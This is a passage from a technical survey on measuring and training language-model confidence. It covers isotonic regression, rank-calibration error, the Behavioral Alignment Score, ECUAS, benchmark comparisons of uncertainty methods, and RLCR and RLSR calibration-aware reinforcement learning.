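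A confidence score can be well calibrated and rank answers well without responding to the answer itself. In a simulation with 100,000 questions and ten answers to each, *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a score that depended only on how hard the question was. The score did well on both calibration and ranking, even though it gave right and wrong answers to the same question the same confidence. Such a score is no help in choosing between several answers to one question, and an evaluation with only one answer per question can't detect the problem.

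### Repairing the numbers with isotonic regression

If a ranking is good and only the confidence numbers are wrong, an operator with a set of graded answers can replace them. Isotonic regression, a common method, finds the probabilities that best fit the graded answers without giving a higher original score a lower probability.

The procedure starts with the least confident answer and works upwards. Each answer begins as its own group, with a value of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Whenever a group has a higher share of right answers than the group just above it, the procedure merges the two and gives them their combined share. In System B, the last two answers are wrong and stay at 0. The answers in places 8, 7 and 6 are right, but those in places 5 and 4 are wrong, so all five merge into one group and each gets a value of 3/5. The top three are right and stay at 1.

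| Place in the ranking | 1–3 | 4–8 | 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired confidence | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The procedure uses only the order of the scores, so it gives both the high scores and the spread scores these values. The Brier score falls to 0.12.

The repair never reverses the order of two answers, but it does create ties, which affect ranking metrics. AUROC rises from 0.75 to 0.875 because six pairs of answers that were in the wrong order are now tied and get half credit. AP, by the step formula, rises from 0.855 to 0.875. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves more generally that the ROC curve after the repair is the convex hull of the original curve, with a straight line across every dent. The repair adds no new information about individual answers, so a rise like this is not evidence of a better scoring method.

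These figures also look better than they should because they come from the same ten answers used to set the new values. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that isotonic regression has zero calibration error on the data used to fit it, so an evaluator has to test it on other questions. With few graded answers, isotonic regression can also produce values that are far too extreme. Three right answers don't justify a confidence of 100%, and one later error at that score would make log loss infinite.

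This method suits stated percentages because it assumes nothing about how they were produced. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) used it for that reason, fitting a separate correction for each prompted model on 500 support tickets. Temperature scaling, a popular alternative, adjusts a model's raw outputs, so it doesn't apply directly to percentages written as text.

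There is an older argument that ranking is more basic than accurate confidence. *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (2012) shows that isotonic regression recovers the true probabilities if the ranking is the best possible. But no correction that preserves the order can move a right answer above a wrong one that outranks it. So if an operator can obtain graded answers from the intended use, inaccurate confidence scores are a much smaller problem than a bad ranking.

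### Rank-calibration

Semantic entropy and many other scores are not probabilities, so computing their ECE makes no sense. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, propose a weaker test that works on any scale. A score is rank-calibrated if answers with higher confidence are better on average.

To measure the rank-calibration error (RCE), an evaluator sorts the answers into equal-sized bins by confidence. For each bin, the evaluator compares the share of other bins that are at least as confident with the share that are at least as accurate, then averages the differences. System B's ten answers make five bins of two:

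| Bin, from most to least confident | Accuracy | Others at least as confident | Others at least as accurate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 50% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 50% | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 100% | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0% | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 |

The RCE is 0.30 for both the high scores and the spread scores. Most of it comes from the second and fourth bins, which are in the wrong order. The method also works with graded quality scores instead of right-or-wrong labels.

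Huang and colleagues prove that, for right-or-wrong labels, any confidence score with an RCE of zero can be perfectly calibrated by adjusting its values without changing their order. Otherwise, neither error determines the other, because for any two values above 0 and up to 0.5, some confidence score has the first as its RCE and the second as its ECE.

A model can have a low RCE even when its confidence scores barely separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose half of a model's answers have high confidence and are right 61% of the time, while the other half have low confidence and are right 59% of the time. The RCE is zero, but the AUROC is only about 0.51. RCE tests whether higher confidence ever goes with lower accuracy, which is useful but not enough to choose a scoring method.

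Isotonic regression can't fix a bad RCE, because it never reorders the bins. Huang and colleagues instead used histogram binning, which replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin. For System B, this would move the fourth bin above the second. In their experiments with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, histogram binning reduced the RCE of semantic entropy in every reported setting. On the reading test SQuAD, for example, the RCE fell from 0.100 to 0.037.

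### The Behavioral Alignment Score

None of these measures shows how much harm inaccurate confidence numbers do in practice. Wu and colleagues derive one that does, the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS), from their penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A user with threshold t trusts the stated confidence s and accepts the answer whenever s is at least t.

Different users have different thresholds, so BAS averages over all values of t from 0 to 1. Only users with t up to s accept the answer. If it is right, each of them gains 1 point, and the average is s. If it is wrong, the average is

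−∫₀ˢ t/(1 − t) dt = s + ln(1 − s).

BAS is the mean of these values over all answers. The high scores get −0.15, the spread-out scores get 0.29, and the constant 0.6 gets 0.23. Refusing every question or always stating 0% would give 0. A negative BAS therefore means that, averaged over all thresholds, users would have done better to ignore the model than to trust its confidence.

Like the Brier score, BAS is proper. An answer with stated confidence s and probability p of being right has an expected score of s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s). The slope of this expression in s is 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − s), which is positive when s is below p, zero at p and negative above it, so the expected score is highest when the stated confidence equals p.

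Unlike log loss, BAS penalizes overconfidence much more than underconfidence. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a model gives one right answer and one wrong one. Log loss is 3.45 whether the model states 99.9% confidence in both or 0.1% in both. BAS is −2.45 in the first case and almost exactly 0 in the second, because a model that is far too cautious is merely useless.

BAS has no lower limit, so one near-certain error can outweigh many good answers. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which applies BAS to AI agents, attributes some methods' very negative scores to near-maximal confidence in failed attempts. Wu and colleagues cap s at 0.9999 to keep the score finite. A very low BAS depends partly on this arbitrary cap, since an error at the cap scores −8.2 but would score −12.8 if the cap were 0.999999.

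### Twelve models on three tests

Wu and colleagues asked twelve models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, to give an answer and state their confidence in it in the same reply. The questions came from SimpleQA, the medical exam questions of MedQA, and the AIME 2024 and 2025 mathematics competitions.

| Test | Accuracy | ECE | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 9% to 33% | 49% to 84% | −3.86 to −0.48 |
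| MedQA | 75% to 92% | 3% to 14% | 0.39 to 0.76 |
| AIME | 5% to 85% | 6% to 85% | −6.52 to 0.57 |

Every model had a positive BAS on MedQA and a negative one on SimpleQA. The models were confident on both tests, but this was justified only on MedQA. Scores varied most on AIME. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, solved 15% of the problems and scored −6.52. With the cap at 0.9999, stating 100% for every answer would have scored about −6.8, so Phi-4's confidence was close to useless there. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and Mistral's smallest model solved 5%, but GPT-4o had a far worse BAS, at −5.06 against −1.68. The AIME set has only about 60 problems, so smaller differences between models are uncertain.

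The most informative comparison is between Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium on SimpleQA, because the usual metrics barely separate them:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AURC | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 19.4% | 68.1% | 0.75 | −2.97 |
| Mistral Medium | 20.2% | 68.8% | 0.74 | −1.26 |

Llama 3.3 stated almost complete certainty in many more of its wrong answers than Mistral Medium did. This has little effect on ECE, because 95% and 99.99% are close, and it affects AURC only if it changes the order of the answers. But a user with a strict confidence threshold would have accepted those errors and rejected many of Mistral Medium's.

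A prompt that asked for three candidate answers with a probability for each raised Llama 3.3's BAS on SimpleQA from −2.97 to −0.25, and the other four models in this experiment improved too. AURC hardly changed, so the gain came almost entirely from better probabilities rather than a better ranking. Stated confidence also depends on the scale the prompt asks for. Ghosh and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.13 between a model's confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 and its choice among five verbal labels for the same questions. Most of the numbers were 90 or higher, which left little variation in ranking to compare.

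Isotonic regression corrected the stated confidence more thoroughly. Wu and colleagues fitted it on 1,000 SimpleQA questions and tested it on another 1,000. Across the five models, ECE fell from 61–89% to 1.5–6%. For one model, fitting on 50 graded questions worked about as well as fitting on 1,000. Llama 3.3's BAS rose from −2.97 to 0.024.

The new score is still tiny, however. If Llama 3.3 had stated its overall accuracy of 19.4% for every answer, its BAS would have been 0.194 + 0.806 × ln(0.806) = 0.020. By the same calculation, Phi-4 would have scored 0.004, the same as its score after the repair. The repair stopped the stated confidence from doing harm, but the confidence was of little use because it barely ranked correct answers above wrong ones.

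### ECUAS

*ECUASn* (Estienne, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar measure in a different way and generalises it. ECUAS stands for "expected cost for uncertainty augmented systems". It starts from Chow's refusal penalty, γ, and a penalty of 1 for an error. The user accepts an answer when 1 − s is at most γ. Since γ varies between users, ECUAS averages the expected cost over γ, with a weight proportional to γ^(n−1).

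The parameter n determines which users count most. At n = 0, the weight is concentrated on users for whom refusing is cheap and an error is relatively very costly. At n = 1, all values of γ count equally. As n grows, the weight moves to users who find a refusal almost as bad as an error and so accept nearly everything. When the number of possible answers is very large, which Estienne and colleagues assume for free text, the cost of a right answer is

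(1 − s)^(n+1),

and for n above 0, a wrong answer costs an additional

((n + 1)/n) × [1 − (1 − s)^n].

At n = 0, the additional cost becomes −ln(1 − s), and ECUAS equals 1 − BAS. At n = 1, it equals the error rate plus the Brier score. Lower is better, and the results for System B are:

| | High scores | Spread scores | 0.6 for every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 0 | 1.15 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| n = 1 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
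| n = 128 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

By n = 128, the metric nearly equals the error rate, and neither the numbers nor the ranking visibly affects it.

Adding the error rate corrects the Brier score's odd treatment of accuracy. The model that is right half the time and states 50% now scores 0.75, better than the guesser's 0.94. (*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) also combines accuracy and calibration in one metric, by reusing a training reward based on the Brier score.)

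Estienne and colleagues first tested ECUAS on classifiers of text, images and speech, before and after recalibration. For one image classifier, VGG19 on the CIFAR-100 dataset, recalibration cut ECE from 0.197 to 0.044. ECUAS at n = 0 fell from 0.97 to 0.50, on a scale where a system that always states the overall frequency of each class scores 1. But AURC worsened slightly, from 0.082 to 0.092, so an evaluator who looked only at AURC would have rejected the recalibration.

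They then tested four language models on 455 trivia questions, grading the answers by hand. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite:

| Confidence score | Error rate | AUROC | AURC | ECUAS, n = 0 | n = 1 | n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 11.9% | 0.891 | 0.025 | 0.272 | 0.182 | 0.120 |
| P(True) | 11.9% | 0.881 | 0.026 | 0.573 | 0.205 | 0.132 |
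| Stated percentage | 10.8% | 0.853 | 0.024 | 0.462 | 0.188 | 0.109 |

AURC is nearly the same for token probability, P(True) and the stated percentage. At n = 0, token probability is clearly best, because the other two gave some errors too much confidence. At n = 128, the stated percentage is best, but only because the prompt that asked for it also produced slightly better answers. The model made only about 50 errors, and 15 to 20 errors given near-certain confidence would explain the gap between P(True) and token probability at n = 0.

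The best kind of confidence score also varied between models. P(True) was clearly the best of the three for Ministral 3 8B at n = 0 but the worst for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The experiment shows that the choice of metric matters, but it is too small to settle which kind of confidence score to use.

### Should a metric score ranking alone?

AURC and its variants don't penalise inflated or deflated scores as long as the order is right. Estienne and colleagues call this a "major flaw" because people can't easily interpret an uncertainty score that doesn't reflect the probability of being correct. Traub and colleagues, who proposed AUGRC, take the opposite view, arguing that the Brier score and log loss dilute a test of ranking by assessing calibration as well. These measures also can't handle scores that aren't probabilities.

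A simple example supports Traub and colleagues. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and one method assigns confidence 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one. The ranking is perfect, but the Brier score is 0.384 and the BAS is −0.58. A second method that states 60% every time scores better on both, at 0.240 and 0.23. A researcher who chose between them by Brier score or BAS would discard the first method, even though a simple adjustment to its stated confidences could make it perfect.

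The Llama 3.3 results support Estienne and colleagues. Anyone who took the model's percentages on SimpleQA literally would do much worse than if they ignored the model, and its AURC didn't show this. Most people who use a language model can't correct its percentages, because they have no graded answers and see only text.

Estienne and colleagues acknowledge that ECUAS may be inappropriate for users who plan to find their threshold empirically and don't need interpretable scores. Traub and colleagues leave settings where calibrated scores matter to future work. They therefore disagree mostly about which users an evaluation should assume, and it is too strong to call AURC's insensitivity to the confidence values a major flaw in general.

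Ranking metrics suit an operator who will use graded answers to set a threshold, or who sends a fixed share of answers to human checkers. They also suit researchers who compare scores on different scales. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC because its scores are on different scales, with one a stated percentage and another the agreement among a few samples.

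BAS, ECUAS and the Brier score suit people who will act on the confidence number itself. A doctor who reads "90%" next to an answer needs about 90% of such answers to be correct. Users whose threshold changes from one question to the next also need accurate numbers, because a threshold set in advance won't fit every case. A system that sends each question to whichever of two models is more confident needs their numbers to be comparable. If one model's scores are all inflated, the system will send it questions that the other would have answered better, even though neither model's ranking has changed.

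Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in developers' public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) recommends measuring calibration and ranking together. An evaluator could report a ranking metric alongside two proper scores, one for the model's original confidences and one for the same confidences after recalibration fitted on separate questions. The first score would measure how well the percentages serve a user who takes them literally, and the second how well they could serve an operator who has graded answers to recalibrate with.

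## Which methods rank answers best on reasoning benchmarks?

In the broadest recent comparison that includes repeated sampling, agreement among a model's samples generally ranks answers best on factual questions and grade-school mathematics. Some of the largest studies leave out sampling because it takes a lot of compute when every answer includes pages of reasoning. In those studies, the best scores come from a second model that reads the written answer. Training can also improve a model's stated confidence, although the largest gains are often in calibration rather than ranking. All the models tested are weaker than the best models of late 2026.

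### Twenty-one methods on small models

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 scoring methods on factual questions from TriviaQA, mathematics problems from GSM8K and the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. The comparison used two Qwen3 models (1.7 and 4 billion parameters), two Llama 3.2 models (1 and 3 billion) and the much larger DeepSeek-V3 from 2024. The four small models answered both directly and after writing out their reasoning, while DeepSeek-V3 only answered directly.

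Two methods, Deg and EigV, did best on average across seven metrics. Both sample several answers and measure how similar each pair is in meaning. Deg averages these similarities, while EigV treats them as a network and uses the network's eigenvalues to estimate how many different meanings the answers contain.

The averages hide differences between tasks. These are results for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K with written reasoning:

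| Scoring method | Needs repeated samples | AUROC | AUPRC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSDetector | yes | 0.930 | 0.978 | 0.035 |
| SelfCheckGPT | yes | 0.903 | 0.974 | 0.039 |
| EigV | yes | 0.876 | 0.966 | 0.045 |
| Semantic entropy | yes | 0.735 | 0.922 | 0.084 |
| Stated percentage | no | 0.727 | 0.916 | 0.089 |
| P(True) | no | 0.715 | 0.914 | 0.091 |
| Probability of the whole response | no | 0.664 | 0.890 | 0.114 |
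| Geometric mean of token probabilities | no | 0.601 | 0.860 | 0.142 |
| CoT-UQ, best of four versions | no | 0.570 | 0.882 | 0.120 |

The model got about 83% of the problems right, so a random ranking would have an AUPRC of about 0.83 and an AURC of about 0.17. The three metrics mostly rank the methods in the same order here. The exception is CoT-UQ, which has a lower AUROC than the geometric mean but a better AUPRC and AURC, because it does better near the top of the ranking.

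BSDetector, which combines agreement between samples with the model's own judgement of its answer, had the highest AUROC on GSM8K for Qwen3-1.7B and the smaller Llama model. It was much weaker on TriviaQA, where its AUROC was 0.773 for Qwen3-4B, against 0.882 for EigV, and 0.541 for the smaller Llama model, against 0.812 for EigV. Semantic entropy, by contrast, nearly matched EigV on TriviaQA but fell well behind on GSM8K.

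CoT-UQ and Topo-UQ were designed for written reasoning, but neither had an AUROC above 0.62 on this test. The unadjusted probability of the whole response did better than the geometric mean, which is meant to remove the effect of length. This is possibly because models write more when a problem is hard, so longer responses are more likely to be wrong.

Ecc had the worst AUROC, most likely because of a sign error. For the same model, it scored 0.232 on GSM8K and 0.190 on TriviaQA. An AUROC this far below 0.5 means that the method separates right answers from wrong ones quite well but usually gives the wrong ones higher confidence. Reversing the confidence score would raise the AUROCs to 0.768 and 0.810.

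Agreement was much less useful for code. On HumanEval with reasoning, EigV had an AUROC of 0.449 for Qwen3-4B and 0.603 for Qwen3-1.7B. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so each figure has a margin of about 0.05 either way, and the order of the methods is uncertain. Still, these results give no reason to choose EigV for programming tasks.

Some of the direct-answer results aren't fair comparisons. For Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, EigV had the better AUROC (0.457 against 0.375 for P(True)), but P(True) had the better AUPRC (0.142 against 0.022) and AURC (0.873 against 0.978). EigV's results imply that the model got only about 2% of the problems right, and at that accuracy even a perfect ranking would have an AURC of about 0.90, which is worse than P(True)'s. P(True) must therefore have scored a different and more accurate set of answers, perhaps because its prompt let the model do some working.

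### Scoring a single long answer

*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) leaves out repeated sampling because it would have required generating too many texts. The benchmark used 347,496 reasoning texts with one answer per question from each model, and ten samples per question would have required about 3.5 million.

The study tested six open reasoning models with 4 to 33 billion parameters, including Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B, on 51,951 questions from six datasets covering mathematics, finance, medicine, law and general reasoning. Most of the scoring methods were classifiers trained on 10,000 questions from ten other datasets, so the test also measured how well these classifiers worked on datasets they weren't trained on. A small language model, GPT-5-nano, graded the open-ended answers.

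| Scoring method | AUROC | AUPRC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder that reads the whole response | 0.672 | 0.680 | 0.160 |
| The same, with a layer for the steps of the reasoning | 0.670 | 0.678 | 0.148 |
| Best graph network on the model's activations | 0.659 | 0.664 | 0.154 |
| Classifier using token-probability statistics | 0.639 | 0.655 | 0.178 |
| Stated confidence | 0.603 | 0.696 | 0.279 |
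| Classifier that scores the reasoning chunk by chunk | 0.598 | 0.577 | 0.197 |

These figures are averages over datasets and then over models. The text encoder has the best AUROC, 0.672, but it still ranks a wrong answer above a right one in about a third of pairs. A network with detailed information about the links between reasoning steps reached 0.656, only slightly better than the 0.653 of a much simpler network that reads the steps in order.

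Stated confidence has the best AUPRC despite its low AUROC. Khanmohammadi and colleagues suggest that it identifies some correct answers with high confidence, which would raise precision at the top of the ranking. The stated figures were nearly always high, so ties could also have inflated the area if the software joined the points of the curve with straight lines.

No method was best at both ranking and calibration, so the study describes a trade-off between them. That trade-off results partly from how the researchers selected their classifiers. They weighted AUROC at 0.6 and calibration at 0.4, after finding that selecting by AUROC alone often produced badly calibrated scores.

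Two other choices may have affected the results. The researchers removed about 6.5% of responses, mostly empty ones and ones stuck in repetition, although a real system would have to deal with these. They also limited each response to 4,096 tokens. If this limit cut off some reasoning before the final answer, a text encoder could detect those failures without evaluating the reasoning.

Tao and colleagues also excluded repeated sampling from their main comparison of 80 models. They tested three kinds of score on MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions: token probability, the confidence the model stated as a number, and the amount of hedging in the response as judged by a second language model. One prompt asked for both the number and the hedged wording, so the comparison is fairly well controlled. Judged hedging did best on average, by roughly 10% on both AUROC and ECE.

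This agrees with the text encoder's lead in the larger set of reasoning texts. In both studies, a separate model that reads the response ranks answers better than the confidence number the model gives when asked. The hedging result needs some care, though, because small models often ignored the instructions and the judge treated those responses as very uncertain. Many of them were also wrong, so the score had a good AUROC for a reason unrelated to expressed doubt. The researchers checked the judge only in a small experiment.

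For judged hedging, AUROC and ECE had almost no correlation across the 80 models. The choice among the three kinds of score also affected which models ranked answers well more than it affected which were calibrated. A model that ranks its answers well by token probability may therefore rank them poorly by stated confidence, so a leaderboard based on one kind of score isn't enough to determine which model best recognises its own errors.

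### RLCR: adding calibration to the reward

R-Tuning trained models on labelled examples to say whether they were sure. Newer methods use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. In the standard version for reasoning, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0. This reward favours guessing, as right-or-wrong benchmarks do, and ignores any confidence the model states.

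Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its own uncertainty and a confidence q from 0 to 1. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

y − (q − y)².

The second term is the Brier score. A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 with the same confidence and −0.01 with a confidence of 0.1.

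It may seem that a model could do well by giving answers it knows are wrong and stating 0%. The expected reward rules this out. For an answer with probability p of being right, it is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

If an answer has probability p of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of q = p, which gives an expected reward of p². This is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the reward encourages both accuracy and honest confidence.

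If log loss replaced the Brier score in the reward, a model could learn to give wrong answers to hard questions. An answer with an even chance of being right would have an expected reward of at most 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. The *Beyond Binary Rewards* proof also works for other scoring rules if their penalties are suitably bounded.

The experiments started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from 2024. One version was trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. For many of these, one or both of the passages needed to answer the question had been removed. Another version was trained on 15,000 mathematics problems, and its results are averages over GSM8K, MATH-500 and Big-Math.

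| Model and confidence score | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Maths accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, stated | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 56.1% | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| RLVR, stated | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| RLVR, token probability of the answer | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 72.9% | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| RLVR, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 |
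| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| RLCR after a warm-up, stated | – | – | – | 72.2% | 0.78 | 0.08 |

RLCR ranks answers much better than RLVR's stated confidence does and improves calibration even more, with almost no loss of accuracy. But stated confidence is a weak baseline. On HotpotQA, the token probability of RLVR's answer has a slightly higher AUROC than RLCR, with no extra training. Its ECE is high, but isotonic regression on graded answers could largely correct it. On mathematics, the token probability is almost useless, and a separate classifier ranks answers better than plain RLCR does.

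The classifier is a second 7-billion-parameter model, so training and running it takes a lot of compute. RLCR ranked mathematics answers as well as the classifier did only after a warm-up on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. On five unfamiliar datasets, RLCR was less accurate with the warm-up (44%) than without it (51%).

Good calibration also makes RLCR's stated confidence look more informative than it is. Its Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, but it would have scored 0.235 if it had given 62%, its accuracy, as its confidence in every answer. Most of the improvement from RLVR's 0.37 therefore came from removing overconfidence, and only a little from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

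RLCR's best ranking result was on unfamiliar questions. The version trained on HotpotQA had an average AUROC of 0.68 on six other datasets, while no other method exceeded 0.60. Its ECE on those datasets was 0.21, the lowest of the methods compared but still high. Damani and colleagues suggest that the model benefits from using the same internal representations to solve a problem and to judge the solution. They also note that its confidence must keep adapting during training as its accuracy changes.

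RLCR uses fewer tokens than repeated sampling. Its HotpotQA responses averaged 249 tokens, while RLVR's averaged 92, so ten RLVR samples would take about 920. Without the written analysis, RLCR used 113 tokens, but its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Damani and colleagues also combined the two approaches by sampling several answers and weighting each vote by its stated confidence, which gave higher accuracy than an ordinary majority vote.

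Repeated samples also allow a check without graded answers. If only one answer to a question can be right, the confidences a model gives to different answers shouldn't add up to more than 1. RLCR's totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA, but often higher on unfamiliar datasets, where the model still gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

### Training on AURC

A calibration reward improves ranking only indirectly. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* instead uses AURC itself to train the model, through a method called reinforcement learning for selection reward (RLSR).

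AURC depends on the order of a whole set of answers and can't be computed for a single answer, so RLSR ranks answers in large batches. The model writes 32 answers to each of 48 questions, and the program sorts all 1,536 by stated confidence. An answer's weight is the amount that an error at its rank would add to AURC, multiplied by the number of answers in the batch. The reward is this weight, with a minus sign if the answer is wrong. The average reward is 1 − 2 × AURC, or 0.28 for System A and 0.55 for System B. The program then compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question, so that easy questions don't dominate the training.

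AURC normally penalises errors and gives no reward for correct answers. Rewarding correct answers doesn't change the best possible ranking, but it lets the model learn from its successes, including how confident it should have been.

The study trained RLVR, RLCR and RLSR under the same conditions. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on the kinds of question used in training:

| Training set | Method | AURC | ECE | Accuracy, most confident 10% | Accuracy, most confident 50% |
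|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | RLVR | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% | 41.8% |
| | RLCR | 0.51 | 0.05 | 53.5% | 50.4% |
| | RLSR | 0.44 | 0.24 | 66.0% | 57.2% |
| Mathematics | RLVR | 0.28 | 0.25 | 72.2% | 71.5% |
| | RLCR | 0.26 | 0.12 | 76.7% | 73.6% |
| | RLSR | 0.24 | 0.18 | 78.8% | 76.4% |

RLSR has the best AURC on both HotpotQA and mathematics and worse calibration than RLCR, as expected from its reward. The gain on HotpotQA is large, but the difference of 0.02 on mathematics is small enough to need the reliability checks described in a later section. RLSR also has the best AURC on unfamiliar datasets and with Llama-3.1-8B.

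A method can improve its AURC by getting more questions right, even if it ranks its answers no better. When RLSR answered every question, its error rate was similar to the other methods' and sometimes slightly higher, but it fell faster as RLSR answered fewer questions. This is good evidence that RLSR ranks its answers better.

The study also includes a weaker check, which compares average confidence on the HotpotQA questions that all three models got right with average confidence on those all three got wrong. The gap was 0.37 for RLSR, 0.06 for RLCR and 0.02 for RLVR. Holding the errors fixed across models is a good idea, but a wide gap isn't the same as a good ranking. Averages of 0.45 and 0.39 can separate right from wrong answers as well as averages of 0.89 and 0.52 if scores vary little within each group. AUROC on the same questions would have measured the ranking directly.

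The study also simulated a medical use by choosing a threshold for each method on 1,272 MedQA exam questions, aiming for 75% accuracy, and testing it on another 1,273. RLSR answered 38 of the test questions (3.0%) and got 30 right (78.9%). RLCR answered 18 (1.4%) and got 13 right (72.2%), which missed the target, but one more right answer would have put it above 75%. The clearer finding is that neither 7-billion-parameter model could reach the target without refusing at least 97% of the questions.

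RLCR also did worse on unfamiliar datasets in this study than Damani and colleagues' AUROC of 0.68 would suggest. After training on HotpotQA, its AURC on the six other datasets was 0.46, slightly worse than the untrained model's 0.44. The two studies trained their models separately and used different metrics, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

### Does reasoning improve the ranking?

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same 32-billion-parameter base models. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six datasets or subsets and rated its confidence in each answer on a ten-level scale. The reasoning model did better on all three metrics (ECE, Brier score and AUROC) in 33 of 36 comparisons.

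Results on TriviaQA are the most useful for judging the ranking, because reasoning hardly changed accuracy there:

| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.718 → 0.727 | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct → OR1-Preview | 0.718 → 0.738 | 0.129 → 0.052 | 0.769 → 0.795 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 0.814 → 0.824 | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 |
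| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 0.715 → 0.687 | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.749 → 0.763 |

Calibration improved a lot in three of the four pairs. AUROC rose by 0.10 for GLM but by less than 0.03 for the others, which is a small difference for a comparison on 1,000 questions. Tao and colleagues also found that reasoning models had much better calibration but only modestly better AUROC on MMLU-Pro. Their averages compare different groups of models, but Qwen3 models, which can run with or without extended reasoning, also gave better uncertainty estimates with it.

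In three of Yoon and colleagues' comparisons, the Brier score improved but AUROC fell:

| Test | Ordinary model → reasoning model | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA, mathematics | GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 0.256 → 0.216 | 0.681 → 0.633 |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 0.131 → 0.095 | 0.794 → 0.783 |
| SuperGPQA, other subjects | EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 0.441 → 0.385 | 0.567 → 0.542 |

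Yoon and colleagues attribute these exceptions to the multiple-choice format. The ordinary models usually stated 95%, but if the answer they had worked out wasn't among the options, they chose the nearest one and stated 85%. This habit separated many errors from right answers, and Yoon and colleagues call the resulting advantage "unearned". That seems too harsh for a test of ranking. An answer that doesn't match any option is more likely to be wrong, so stating lower confidence in that case is useful on such a test, though it won't help with questions that have no options.

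The results for reasoning training with RLVR are less favourable. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, it raised accuracy by 23 percentage points on HotpotQA and 17 on mathematics, but the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.54 to 0.50 on HotpotQA and from 0.56 to 0.47 on mathematics. ECE improved on both, so someone who looked only at accuracy and ECE would have missed the decline in ranking.

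In Ou and colleagues' study, the effect of reasoning depends on the scoring method. These are AUROC values for Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA:

| Scoring method | Direct answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.858 | 0.695 |
| Probability of the whole response | 0.847 | 0.654 |
| Geometric mean of token probabilities | 0.821 | 0.638 |
| Stated percentage | 0.731 | 0.741 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.753 | 0.862 |
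| EigV | 0.757 | 0.882 |

P(True) ranked answers best without reasoning, and EigV ranked them best with it. With reasoning, the probability-based scores did much worse, the agreement-based scores did much better, and the stated percentage did about the same. The reported margins of error are about three times as large with reasoning, which suggests that this part of the study used fewer questions, but that wouldn't explain changes this large. The pattern didn't always hold, since EigV's AUROC for the smaller Llama model was 0.81 with or without reasoning.

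Damani and colleagues suggest that token probabilities are inflated because a model usually settles on an answer during its reasoning. By the time it writes the final answer, those tokens are almost certain whether the answer is right or wrong. Sampling several answers separately avoids this problem because the model reasons from the beginning each time and can reach a different answer.

### Why the findings conflict

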